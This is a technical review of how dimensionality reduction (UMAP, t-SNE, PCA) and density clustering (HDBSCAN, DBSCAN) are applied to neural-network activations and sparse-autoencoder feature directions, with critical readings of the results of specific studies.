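*Using UMAP for Clustering*, a page in UMAP's own documentation, calls clustering UMAP's output "somewhat controversial" and warns that UMAP doesn't completely preserve density. It adds that UMAP, like t-SNE, can create false tears, which lead to more clusters than the data contain. HDBSCAN cannot distinguish a false tear from a real gap.

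More output dimensions solve only part of the problem. UMAP is less likely to tear or overlap groups in ten dimensions than in two, because there is more room. But it evens out differences in density when it computes the weights, before it places any points, so extra dimensions can't restore them.

According to UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users can cluster UMAP's output "with care". The developers' argument is based on how the data is connected instead of how dense it is. They say UMAP contracts each connected part of the data into a compact region, which HDBSCAN can then pick out easily. This requires enough data to show which parts are connected.

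UMAP settings for clustering should also differ from those for visualisation. The UMAP documentation recommends a larger n_neighbors, since low values are more likely to turn patterns in the noise into small clusters, and a min_dist at or near 0. A min_dist this low widens the gaps between groups, so clean gaps are not evidence of strong clusters.

### The handwritten digits experiment

The same tutorial compares three ways of clustering 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each a vector of 784 pixel values. Both HDBSCAN runs used a min_cluster_size of 500 and min_samples of 10. The scores are adjusted Rand indices, with the ten digits as the correct groups:

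| Method | Score on all images | Share of images clustered | Score on clustered images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means with 10 clusters, on the pixels | 0.37 | 100% | 0.37 |
| HDBSCAN after PCA to 50 dimensions | 0.05 | 17% | 0.998 |
| HDBSCAN after UMAP to 2 dimensions | 0.92 | 99% | 0.93 |

After PCA, HDBSCAN's clusters were almost entirely correct, but it labelled 83% of the images as noise. The 0.998 score is also less impressive because it covers only about 12,000 images, fewer than the dataset has for two digits, and these may be mostly the easiest digits.

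After UMAP, HDBSCAN clustered more than 57,000 additional images, most of them correctly. UMAP had moved outlying images closer to their neighbours, which in this dataset usually showed the same digit. The comparison doesn't include PCA to 2 dimensions or UMAP to 50, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the number of dimensions.

The experiment also uses images already known to show ten digits, so it tests only whether UMAP helps HDBSCAN find groups that exist. It doesn't measure how often UMAP and HDBSCAN together find groups in data that have none, which is the greater worry for someone exploring the activations of an unfamiliar layer.

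### Reducing to 5 to 20 dimensions

Researchers who cluster texts commonly use UMAP to reduce the data to more than two dimensions. *BERTopic* (2022) describes a tool that finds topics in a collection of documents. The tool turns each document into a vector with a language model, reduces the vectors with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN, and picks out words typical of each cluster.

The paper gives two main reasons for the reduction: distance concentration, and that UMAP preserves more local and global structure than PCA or t-SNE. The comparisons by de Bodt and colleagues and by Kobak and Linderman don't support the second reason well, but UMAP is still the more practical choice for output with five or more dimensions.

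Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) clustered texts after reduction in *PRISM-X*, a study that compares real chatbot users with users simulated by a language model. They used UMAP to reduce text vectors from 3,072 dimensions to 20, with 15 neighbours, a min_dist of 0 and cosine distance. They then ran HDBSCAN at two levels of detail, with min_cluster_size set to 1% and 0.5% of the number of texts, but never below 10. They made a separate two-dimensional UMAP for the picture, so its distortions didn't affect the clusters.

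The UMAP FAQ describes a similar sequence as typical, in which PCA reduces the data to 50 dimensions, UMAP reduces it to between 10 and 20, and HDBSCAN clusters the result. Each reduction can discard information that the next step needs, so a missing cluster may have been lost at any of the three stages.

Reducing the vectors doesn't guarantee good clusters. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) reduced vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 5 with the same UMAP settings as Kirk and colleagues, and compared four clustering algorithms on 288 speeches with 13 known topics. HDBSCAN found 11 clusters and labelled 41.7% of the speeches as noise. The paper concludes that HDBSCAN is the better choice when pure clusters matter more than covering every speech.

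That conclusion depends on how the paper measured purity, which is the share of a speech's cluster that has the same topic as the speech, averaged over all speeches. The paper counted each noise point as its own cluster, which is automatically 100% pure. HDBSCAN labelled 41.7% of the speeches as noise, so they contributed 0.417 of its 0.673 average. The 58.3% it assigned to clusters had an average purity of only (0.673 − 0.417) / 0.583, or about 0.44.

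The silhouette score was fairly good at 0.532, but the adjusted Rand index was only 0.104. The clusters were well separated, apparently in the reduced space, but matched the known topics only slightly better than chance. A silhouette score computed after UMAP partly measures how tightly UMAP packed the points.

### Advice against clustering on the flat map

De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering on 2D maps as part of a broader rule, "Do not perform downstream analysis on 2D embeddings". They prefer to cluster data with more dimensions and use the 2D map only to explore and communicate. The digits tutorial clusters a 2D map, although it calls the digits an unusually simple dataset and suggests trying different numbers of dimensions. Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, co-wrote the review, so the advice doesn't come only from people outside UMAP's development.

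In their review, De Bodt and colleagues are more open to intermediate reductions. They accept that clustering can be difficult in the original space and point to spectral clustering, which has long applied k-means to a reduced version of the data. They describe recent results with 5 to 10 dimensions as promising, citing *BERTopic* as one of two examples, but say the approach still needs benchmarks and theory.

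Nobody has established the best number of dimensions to reduce to. De Bodt and colleagues suggest that it may be related to the data's intrinsic dimension. If so, for activations with an intrinsic dimension near 20, UMAP would lose more structure when reducing to 5 dimensions than to 20. This is only a guess, and an easy way to check it is to repeat the clustering at 5, 10 and 20 dimensions and see which clusters remain.

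### Comparing whole pipelines on failures of vision networks

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They wanted to group the images on which a network fails so that an engineer can look at each group and see the cause. They used six networks for cars, including ones that detect a driver's gaze, predict the steering angle and check for unattended children.

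To know the right answer, they made some of the images fail on purpose, for example by blurring them, darkening them or drawing sunglasses on a driver. They then tested 99 pipelines, which combined 11 ways of turning an image into a vector with three reductions (none, PCA to 10 dimensions and UMAP to 2) and three clustering algorithms. Two measures matter here:

- **Purity** is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause of failure, averaged over the clusters.
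- **Coverage** is the share of causes that have at least one cluster in which 90% or more of the images show that cause.

The best vectors were activations from four image classifiers that other researchers had trained on a general collection of photographs. Averaging the published results over these four classifiers gives:

| Algorithm | Purity: original, PCA, UMAP | Coverage: original, PCA, UMAP |
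|---|---|---|
| k-means | 85%, 75%, 88% | 66%, 42%, 73% |
| DBSCAN | 73%, 81%, 92% | 42%, 46%, 95% |
| HDBSCAN | 82%, 65%, 70% | 66%, 37%, 42% |

UMAP greatly improved DBSCAN's results, and Attaoui and colleagues recommend combining the two. HDBSCAN did better on both measures with the original vectors. With activations from the classifier ResNet-50, its purity was 93.8% on the original 2,048 dimensions and 61.4% after UMAP. Reduction improved HDBSCAN's results only for VGG-16, which has the shortest vectors.

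This is the opposite of what the digits experiment suggests. One possible reason is that the collections were small, with about 100 to 800 images each, so UMAP had little data from which to learn which images were connected. Another is that the researchers adjusted DBSCAN's settings to each set of vectors but describe no such procedure for HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN settings that suited the original vectors may have worked badly after UMAP changed the densities.

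Small clusters also score better on these measures because they are more likely to be pure. HDBSCAN on the original ResNet-50 vectors produced 284 clusters across the six networks but covered only 24 of the 29 causes, or almost 12 clusters per covered cause. UMAP and DBSCAN with VGG-16 covered 28 causes with 174 clusters. Neither measure penalises an algorithm for labelling images as noise.

Rare causes were harder for every retested pipeline. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the images, average purity was 94% for UMAP and DBSCAN with VGG-16, and 79% for HDBSCAN on the original ResNet-50 vectors. None of the pipelines did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the images. A pipeline that finds the main groups of activations may therefore miss a small, unusual one.

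### TOPOMAP's search for the best combination

De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TOPOMAP*, compared pipelines without deciding in advance what the clusters should be. They reduced and clustered six datasets in many ways, then trained a neural network to predict each item's cluster from the original, unreduced data. If the network confused two clusters, they took this as a sign that the clusters had no distinguishing features. They ranked each pipeline by the network's accuracy on its most easily confused pair, where guessing would give about 0.5. These were the winners:

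| Data | Reduction | Clustering | Clusters | Accuracy on the hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | SVD, a close relative of PCA | k-means | 90 | 0.94 |
| Small photographs | PCA | k-means | 40 | 0.92 |
| Speech recordings | t-SNE | k-means | 40 | 0.44 |
| News articles | PCA | BIRCH, a hierarchical method | 138 | 0.68 |
| Road images | t-SNE | BIRCH | 9 | 0.99 |
| Images of eyes | LDA, which uses known labels | k-means | 27 | 0.92 |

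No combination won on more than one dataset, and none of the winners used UMAP or HDBSCAN, though both were candidates. But the test favours algorithms like k-means, because a network can easily learn which side of a straight cut a point lies on, even if the cut runs through the middle of an evenly filled cloud of points. High accuracy therefore shows that the clusters differ in some learnable way, but not that there is a gap between them.

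De Vita and colleagues also asked 80 people to sort images into pairs of clusters. For digits, people tended to do better on the pairs that were easier for the network, with a correlation of 0.74. For the small photographs, the correlation was only 0.35 and not statistically significant. Clusters that a network can tell apart may therefore mean little to a person trying to name them.

The two winning pipelines that used t-SNE had silhouette scores of about 0.38, while the other four scored between −0.09 and 0.12. But one of the two, used on the speech recordings, produced a pair of clusters that the network couldn't distinguish at all. De Vita and colleagues clustered raw inputs and deliberately left out activations, so their ranking doesn't show which pipeline suits activations best. Their method of checking clusters against the unreduced data would work just as well on activations.

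## Maps and clusters of activations: what studies have found

### Food captions in an image generator

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise from a random starting pattern. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) used t-SNE and HDBSCAN to look for unexpected associations in version 1.5. Clustering might reveal biases that researchers would miss if they tested only for those they had already thought of, such as gender bias.

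Zeng and colleagues took their vectors from the middle layer, which has 1,280 channels. Each channel is an 8 × 8 grid of positions covering the image, so laying all the grids end to end gives a vector of 81,920 numbers. Because these activations normally change from one noise-removal step to the next, they added a small module that lets the model predict the finished image in one step, and kept the vector from that step. They did this for 24,700 captions of food photographs and 500,000 captions from LAION, a large collection of captioned images.

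The paper gives no perplexity, min_cluster_size or share of noise points, so readers can't judge how much the result depends on the settings. The cluster numbers for the food captions go up to at least 136. ChatGPT named each cluster by summarising its captions. Some clusters correspond to kinds of food, such as pies, salads and stir-fried noodles, and others to kinds of tableware. The dishes in cluster 8 have only a square plate in common, and cluster 98 contains rectangular plates.

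Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on geometry, perhaps more than on ingredients. This result may come partly from how they built the vectors, because the distance between two vectors compares each grid position only with the same position in the other image. A square plate probably affects the same edge and corner positions in every image, while noodles can lie anywhere on the plate. Averaging each channel over its 64 positions before clustering would show whether the plate clusters depend on layout.

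### Closeness read from the map

The paper also proposes using distances between clusters to learn which concepts the model represents similarly. According to its supplement, clustering and cosine distances use the full 81,920 numbers, so t-SNE did not affect which captions share a cluster. But the paper reports no distances between clusters computed from those numbers. Its observations about closeness all come from the t-SNE picture, where soups lie near noodles, Asian soups lie towards the top and Western soups towards the bottom, and "chicken soup" overlaps with "chicken noodle soup".

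The picture can't support the claim, because t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between clusters. The model may still encode Asian soups more like one another than like Western ones, and computing the cosine distances between the cluster averages would quickly test this. The overlap of the two chicken soups is also ambiguous. The flat map may have mixed categories that the full vectors separate, or the captions may be nearly the same.

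Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such distances would be informative. For ten professions, Zeng and colleagues measured how much farther a neutral prompt's vector lay from the female version of the prompt than from the male version. They then generated images from the neutral prompts and used a classifier to label the people in them. The difference was 0.0470 for pilots, and 1.67% of the pilot images showed women. For teachers, the difference was −0.0003, and 58.33% of the images showed women. Across the ten professions, the two measures have a rank correlation of about −0.83, so at least for gender, distances in the original space are related to the images the model generates.

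The clusters have some support beyond the picture. Zeng and colleagues averaged the vectors in the square-plate cluster and added this average to the middle layer while the model generated new images. The food then appeared on square plates, and subtracting the average removed them. They show example images but report no success rate. Averaging the vectors for any large set of captions about square plates would probably work too, even if no gap separated them from other captions, so the experiment is better evidence that the cluster is about square plates than that it is separate from other captions.

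### Repeated runs and stray points

Ning and colleagues are unusually open about how much their UMAP maps of attention and feed-forward outputs varied between runs. The maps cover the middle blocks, which they define as 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMA-7B, counting from 0. (They call the first model GPT-2 Large, but they count 12 blocks, which matches GPT-2 Small.) They fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors from old books, using cosine distance, and then placed another 500,000 on the map.

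The two kinds of output stayed separate in every run for both models. The PCA plots are stronger evidence of this separation because PCA never pushes points apart, but they show vectors averaged over passages, so they establish only that typical outputs differ. A classifier could be used to measure how reliably individual vectors can be told apart.

The GPT-2 maps barely changed between runs, but the LLaMA maps were less reliable. Three of the six shown contain a few distant stray points, which stretch the picture and squeeze the other points into a smaller area. In one of these maps, the main cloud is severely compressed.

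For one such map, Ning and colleagues searched the first 15 of their 64 passages for the strays and found them in two. In one passage, the only stray among 90,068 vectors was for a full stop after the words "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe. The other passage had 137 strays, nearly all for vertical bars and all from the attention output of block 19. The vectors for the bars had cosine similarities of about 0.9 to each other. The full stop's vector had a similarity of only about 0.08 to one of the bars, but UMAP placed the two almost on top of each other. Two points in the same remote spot of a map can therefore be nearly at right angles in the original space.

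The strays were not unusually short vectors, and a day of adjusting settings did not remove them. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made them almost certain to appear, which Ning and colleagues could not explain. A small group of similar vectors may lose its links to the rest once the sample contains enough of its members to fill one another's neighbour lists. Only repulsion then acts between the group and the main cloud. A sample of 100,000 from their 5.8 million vectors would include about 2 of the 137 strays, and a sample of 500,000 about 12.

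### A map of truthfulness beside a classifier

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* uses classifiers to check its t-SNE maps. The study ran versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with compressed weights on 400 items from each of four benchmarks. Each item joined a prompt to a true or false answer supplied by the benchmark, so the study examines how models encode false statements they are given rather than ones they make up. It kept the last token's vector at every layer and drew the t-SNE maps at a perplexity of 30.

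The false answers in the TruthfulQA benchmark imitate common human mistakes. In t-SNE maps of activations on this benchmark, true and false answers form two fairly distinct clouds at layer 14 of Llama and layer 19 of Qwen. The study also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, on 70% of the items and tested it on another 20%. The probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random true item above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. At the best layers, the probe scored 0.914 for Llama and 0.915 for Qwen.

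According to the paper, the Qwen map confirms that the separation is real and not an artefact of the classifier. The probe's score is better evidence than the map because it comes from items held out of training, whereas t-SNE can show a slight difference as a wide gap.

Even a probe needs good data. On a benchmark of simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets, the probes scored at least 0.998. But the benchmark's 200 true items draw on only 78 facts. Unless the study reworded the statements, many of these items must be repeats, and the same sentence could have appeared in both the training and test data.

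The paper's remaining maps show how a sensible-looking rule can select the wrong layer. For each combination of model and benchmark, the study mapped the layer where the averages of the true and false items were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In 6 of the 12 combinations this was layer 0, the token vectors before any block has processed them. The last token's vector there depends only on which token it is, so the network cannot yet have compared the answer with the question. The paper attributes the separation to the words themselves (lexical effects), and the true and false items overlap heavily on these maps.

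### Sixteen documents on a map

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) also presents t-SNE maps as confirmation, but with only 16 points. Vasilenko tests whether Llama 3.1 8B similarly encodes different wordings of an identity document, which sets out an AI agent's priorities, memory and way of reasoning. The points represent the original document, seven paraphrases, documents for seven other agents and a five-sentence summary of the original. Each point's vector is an average over all tokens at layer 8, 16 or 24, and the t-SNE perplexity was 5.

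Vasilenko writes in the results section that the maps "confirm visual separation" between the paraphrases and the other agents, but states in the appendix that t-SNE is for visualisation only and is not statistical evidence. The statement in the appendix is correct, and the map is hardly needed, since 16 documents have only 120 pairwise distances. Vasilenko shows them all for layer 16 in a coloured grid. The original and its paraphrases are 0.0121 apart on average, compared with 0.0329 between them and the other agents. At layers 8 and 24, every distance within this group is smaller than every distance from it to another agent.

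The separation is clear in this sample, but the reported p-values are too small. The t-tests treat 84 distances as independent although they come from only 15 documents. Vasilenko also reports p below 0.0001 from a test that shuffles the labels 10,000 times. But there are only 6,435 ways to split 15 documents into groups of 8 and 7, so shuffling whole documents could not give a p-value below about 0.00016.

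Vasilenko also tested paraphrases of a document for another agent, a financial analyst. They formed a tight group too, and Vasilenko accepts that paraphrases of any coherent document would probably do so. The paraphrases of the original document were somewhat closer together than the analyst's, but the original is also about four times as long. The grouping also depends on averaging the token vectors. When only the last token's vector was used, the average distances at layer 8 were nearly the same, at 0.234 within the group and 0.238 to the other agents.

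### Groups of inputs that a network treats alike

In 2022, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski proposed a method for finding groups of inputs that produce similar activations across a whole layer. They called these groups neural activation patterns. For an image network, the method averages each channel over all positions, which removes the effect of layout, and rescales the averages. It then runs HDBSCAN with leaf selection and a min_cluster_size of 5.

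In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two layers of the image classifier ResNet-50, using up to 12,832 photographs. With the recommended settings, HDBSCAN labelled 73% to 95% of the photographs as noise. The clusters therefore describe only a minority of what each layer encodes, though they may well have clear themes.

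Their refinement summarises the distribution of each channel's values with ten numbers instead of one average, and compares these summaries using a distance designed for probability distributions. The refinement didn't reduce the noise under leaf selection, but switching to excess-of-mass selection did.

They were mainly interested in DeepRx, a network that recovers the transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. They clustered its activations for 40,000 simulated signals and varied min_cluster_size. These are some of the results for one layer with excess of mass:

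| min_cluster_size | Noise points, original method | Noise points, refined method | Refined method after UMAP to 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8,935 | 18,543 | 236 clusters, 19,279 noise points |
| 13 | 37,495 | 18,595 | 218 clusters, 21,222 noise points |
| 15 | 37,764 | 18,389 | 2 clusters, no noise points |
| 17 | 37,126 | 18,699 | 142 clusters, 19,950 noise points |

The refined method was much steadier over this range, although the number of points it labelled as noise also jumped at smaller minimum sizes, from 316 at a minimum of 3 to 22,137 at 7. Adding UMAP made the number of clusters fluctuate widely. On another layer, it raised the number from 139 to 1,176. Some of the 139 clusters corresponded to very weak or very strong signals, but Tuononen and colleagues found no physical meaning in the 1,176 and suspect that UMAP had fragmented the data.

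Stable settings did not produce meaningful groups either. With a minimum cluster size of 5, the original method put 38,373 of the 40,000 signals into one cluster and 13 into the other two combined. The refined method found one cluster of 33,063 and seven with 5 to 14 members each. The density-based validity scores were close to zero, at 0.056 and 0.014.

Tuononen and colleagues used a two-dimensional UMAP map only for visualisation, and it showed a continuous band along which the signal-to-noise ratio changed gradually. UMAP may have narrowed the band, but the order along it is good evidence because UMAP did not use the signal-to-noise ratios. They conclude that this layer encodes signal quality on a continuous scale, which fits how conventional receivers adapt to noise. HDBSCAN's failure to find substantial clusters supports this conclusion.

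They also tested the clusters on new signals. Some had echoes spread over 1,000 nanoseconds, while DeepRx had trained on spreads of at most 300 nanoseconds. The original method assigned 15.6% of these unfamiliar signals to a cluster, and the refined method assigned only two. For new signals of the familiar kind, the original method assigned 91.8% and the refined method 79.0%. The refined method is evidently better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, at least in this one scenario. But nearly all the clustered signals belong to one group, so the test measures how well HDBSCAN outlines the data as a whole and can't validate any division within it.

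### Clusters from a second training run

If clusters reflect how a task shapes a network, training the network again should produce similar ones. Nguyen and Kornblith tested this with image classifiers in *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023). They trained the networks to recognise broad categories, each made up of four narrower classes that were not used as labels. They then clustered the activations within each category to see whether the clusters matched the narrower classes.

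Three training runs of the network VGG-16 produced clusters that matched the narrower classes about equally well. But the clusters were quite different from run to run, with a low adjusted Rand index between runs at most layers. Two networks can therefore score equally against known labels and still group their inputs differently.

Part of the inconsistency may come from the clustering method, which merges the closest groups until it reaches a preset number of clusters. It has to divide a category even where there are no gaps, and the divisions could easily fall in different places from run to run. Consistent with this, when Nguyen and Kornblith built the broad categories from unrelated classes, the clusters were closer to the true classes and the runs agreed much better in the last layers.

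A layer can contain information about classes even when its activations cluster poorly. In ResNet-50, probe accuracy for the narrower classes rose almost steadily with depth, while cluster quality went up and down from layer to layer.

### Maps of token susceptibilities

Some recent maps arrange tokens by their susceptibilities instead of their activations. A susceptibility is, roughly, how strongly one part of a network would respond if a given token, in its context, counted slightly more in the training data. Each token has one susceptibility for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Two tokens are close if the same heads respond to both in similar ways, even if their activations differ.

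*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses UMAP to map these vectors at several stages in the training of a small two-layer language model. The map forms a long, thin shape that the paper calls the rainbow serpent. UMAP may have exaggerated its thinness, but there is independent evidence for its length, because the tokens' positions from end to end follow their average susceptibility across heads, which also matches the first PCA direction. The colours mark types of token, such as the start or end of a word, and become more organised as training proceeds. The paper also supports this finding with plots of each type's susceptibilities over time.

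*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and finds 510 clusters, including prepositions, HTML tags and the names of variables at the start of equations. The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. Choosing at random is better than showing the best examples, but a cluster made up entirely of one word would also pass this check, so it would help to compare the result with clusters based only on the token and its immediate neighbours.

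The companion page *Interesting examples* compares maps of Pythia models of different sizes. On the map for the model with 160 million parameters, the double spaces between multiple-choice answers form a streak. The map for the 70-million-parameter model has no such streak, and the page suggests that the smaller model doesn't "know" the pattern. Measuring how well each model predicts the double space would be a more direct test. The page also links some groups to features that Bricken and colleagues found by applying a sparse autoencoder to a different model. For instance, commas split into two lobes on the 160-million-parameter map, and one of those features responds to commas in lists of names.

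## Maps and clusters of learned feature directions

Researchers map and cluster feature directions mainly because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, too many to read one by one. Training fixes these directions in the autoencoder's decoder matrix, so a map of them, unlike a map of activations, doesn't depend on which texts a researcher runs through the network.

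### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed that their features fell into groups. Several responded to Arabic script, for example, and several to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger dictionaries had larger groups, a pattern they called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 entries had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

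Bricken and colleagues put all 20,992 directions from the three dictionaries on one UMAP map to see whether the families also showed up in the directions. They used cosine distance, 15 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.01. The base64 and Arabic features formed tight groups, and the team concluded that similar features have small angles between their directions. The map is weak evidence for this, because UMAP can pack even distant neighbours into tight groups, especially at such a low min_dist. A table of cosine similarities between the base64 directions would have settled the question.

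The stronger evidence for splitting came from what the features do. In the smallest dictionary, a single base64 feature responds to every token of a base64 string. In the next one, three features together cover the same tokens. One responds more to letters and another to digits. These two predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much less weight. This makes sense because "89" is one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

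The third feature seemed to follow no rule until researchers decoded the strings that activated it most. Those strings decoded to readable text, while the top strings for the other two features did not, and none of this evidence depends on UMAP.

Bricken and colleagues also traced families of related features across dictionaries by comparing when the features are active. They computed the cosine similarity between two features' activations on the tokens where one of them fires, repeated this for the tokens where the other fires, and linked the pair if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. Three features for technical writing in the smallest dictionary were linked to many narrower ones in the larger dictionaries, such as "the" in texts about machine learning. Features also merged, so some narrow features had more than one parent. HDBSCAN's tree gives every cluster a single parent, so it can't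 fully represent such a family.

The result also depends on which vectors the researcher maps. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, as well as a decoder direction. The encoder vectors of the three base64 features were further apart than their decoder directions. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda described a more extreme case from another small model, in which more than half of the features were almost never active. Nearly all of these rarely active features had the same encoder vector but different decoder directions. A map of encoder vectors would probably show them as one huge island, while a map of decoder directions would scatter them.

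### Why related features point in similar directions

Bricken and colleagues suspect that related features have similar directions mainly because they have similar effects. For example, the model should make nearly the same predictions after a base64 letter as after a base64 digit, so it benefits from encoding the two with similar vectors.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that word co-occurrence can also produce such families, without a language model. They cut Wikipedia text into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. They then trained a simple autoencoder to compress these 10,000 zeros and ones into a much shorter vector and rebuild them. Each word i gets a direction wᵢ, and the rebuilt value for the word is

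ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here fⱼ is 1 if word j is in the passage and 0 otherwise, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have a dot product of 0.3. Whenever "December" is in the passage, it adds 0.3 to the rebuilt value for "Christmas". This is an error if "Christmas" is absent but helps if it is present. Because the two words often occur together, the overlap can be useful on average.

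When the autoencoder compressed each passage to 200 numbers, a UMAP plot of the word directions showed groups such as sports, verbs and proper names. The groups were weaker with 800 numbers, but became stronger again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training.

The directions for the 12 months also formed a circle in a PCA plot, as did the month columns of the raw word data. The circle is better evidence than the groups because it doesn't depend on UMAP. It shows that co-occurrence alone can produce such a circle, although there may be other causes in language models. A ring of month features in a language model could therefore reflect which months appear together in text, so it doesn't show that the model calculates with dates.

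### Running HDBSCAN on a whole dictionary

Bricken and colleagues used HDBSCAN to organise a browsable list of the 4,608 features in their two smaller dictionaries. They ran it with a min_cluster_size of 3 on a 10-dimensional UMAP reduction, but they don't report how many features it labelled as noise.

In 2024, a research team ran HDBSCAN directly on the decoder matrices of existing sparse autoencoders, one per layer, for two larger models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They wanted to see whether the directions alone would reveal families of features. Each GPT-2 autoencoder had 24,576 features, and each Gemma autoencoder had about 16,000. The team hoped that HDBSCAN would also label useless features as noise, such as the many that respond only to the start of a text.

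The team almost certainly clustered the features before reducing them with UMAP, so UMAP's distortions can't have created the clusters. The team says that it applied HDBSCAN to the decoder matrix with cosine similarity, and it describes the features on its maps as clustered first and then reduced with UMAP. The write-up is somewhat ambiguous because another passage describes UMAP as preprocessing, which would mean that HDBSCAN ran on the reduced data, but that passage concerns a planned follow-up.

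The order does affect how to read the maps, though, because the team removed the noise points before drawing them. A map shows only features that HDBSCAN had already sorted into dense groups, so clear islands are to be expected and are weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

The settings given for the GPT-2 maps are a min_cluster_size of 3, min_samples of 3 and an ε of 0.3, presumably HDBSCAN's cluster_selection_epsilon. If the distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity, HDBSCAN would not separate groups that join at a similarity above 0.7. If it was the Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1, a common substitute, the limit would be 0.955. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to know which distance was used.

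Some of the clusters are easy to interpret:

| GPT-2 layer | Features in the cluster | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern" |
| 5 | 5 | The word "side" in different uses |
| 5 | 8 | Days of the week, and "yesterday" |

Another cluster covers "points" in the sense of percentages, scores and directions. In a PCA plot, the eight features for days formed a curve like the one other researchers found in GPT-2's activations.

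The compass cluster comes from the dictionary for layer 0, which describes the vectors that enter the first block. These vectors depend only on the token and its position, so the cluster shows that GPT-2 starts with similar vectors for "northern" and "southern", before it has used any context. The "side" and weekday clusters come from a later layer, so they could reflect more of the network's processing.

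### Readable clusters and an unassigned majority

HDBSCAN left most features unclustered. It clustered the largest share in layer 4 of GPT-2, where it assigned about 35% of features (roughly 8,600) to clusters and left 16,000 as noise. It labelled more than 90% as noise in every layer of Gemma and, with some settings, a similar share in GPT-2's last layer.

One likely reason is that directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly at right angles to each other. If a dictionary held 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest neighbour of a typical direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. A feature without close neighbours is almost equally far from everything else, so it can't belong to a density peak.

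Dictionary size may explain part of the difference between the models. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 32 entries per dimension, while the Gemma ones have about 7. If larger dictionaries split features into bigger families, the GPT-2 dictionaries should have more features with close relatives. Running the same analysis on the available Gemma dictionaries with 65,000 entries would test this.

The clusters were also small. HDBSCAN numbers clusters from 0, and the numbers in layer 5 go up to at least 1,296, so that layer had at least 1,297 clusters. If they held no more than 35% of the layer's features, the average cluster had at most six or seven members. With a minimum cluster size of 3, HDBSCAN was probably finding many small sets of close neighbours rather than broad subject areas.

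The features HDBSCAN left unassigned are not necessarily faulty or meaningless, and the noise label covered far too many features to work as a filter for useless ones. The team acknowledges that the proportions of features labelled as noise cast some doubt on the results. They suggest starting from the readable clusters and assigning other features to them by nearest neighbours. That would label more features, but it would also discard the information that HDBSCAN found no clear group for them.

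The examples show that some features form recognisable families by direction alone, but we can't tell how common this is because the team chose which clusters to present and reports no success rate. A fairer test would ask readers to name 50 randomly drawn clusters without knowing where each came from. They would also name 50 comparison sets, each made of a random feature that HDBSCAN labelled as noise and that feature's nearest neighbours. If the comparison sets are just as easy to name as the clusters, HDBSCAN adds little to what nearest-neighbour lists already provide.

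The team also suggests that a cluster in a large dictionary could stand in for one feature of a smaller dictionary, which would reverse feature splitting. This is plausible for the compass directions, but the match can't always be one to one because features also merge between dictionaries. A researcher could test the suggestion by training a smaller autoencoder on the same layer and seeing whether one of its features is active on the same tokens as the whole cluster.

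### Splitting a single feature by its inputs

Clustering can also sort the texts that activate a single feature into groups. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this to find features with several unrelated meanings. Its features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate a whole feed-forward network instead of reconstructing a single activation.

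For each feature, they sampled 100 texts that activate it, from weakly to strongly. For each text, they listed the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. The similarity of two texts is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists. Two texts with different words can therefore be similar if the network activates the feature in the same way for both.

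The clusters depend heavily on the distance threshold, eps. Suppose two texts have ten contributors each and share four, so their similarity is 4/16 = 0.25 and their distance is 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 links them directly, but one of 0.7 doesn't. The main text names the clustering algorithm as DBSCAN, but the appendix names it as HDBSCAN.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues show the effect on a feature that responds to colour words, mostly in descriptions of clothing. At 0.8, the texts form one cluster. At 0.7, white clothes form one cluster and green or black bags and boxes form another, while white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock become outliers. They judge that the single cluster gives the clearer interpretation. They used 0.7 in the study, and report that it often splits features that have a single meaning, like this one. The narrower groups may still reflect real differences in how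 the network activates the feature.

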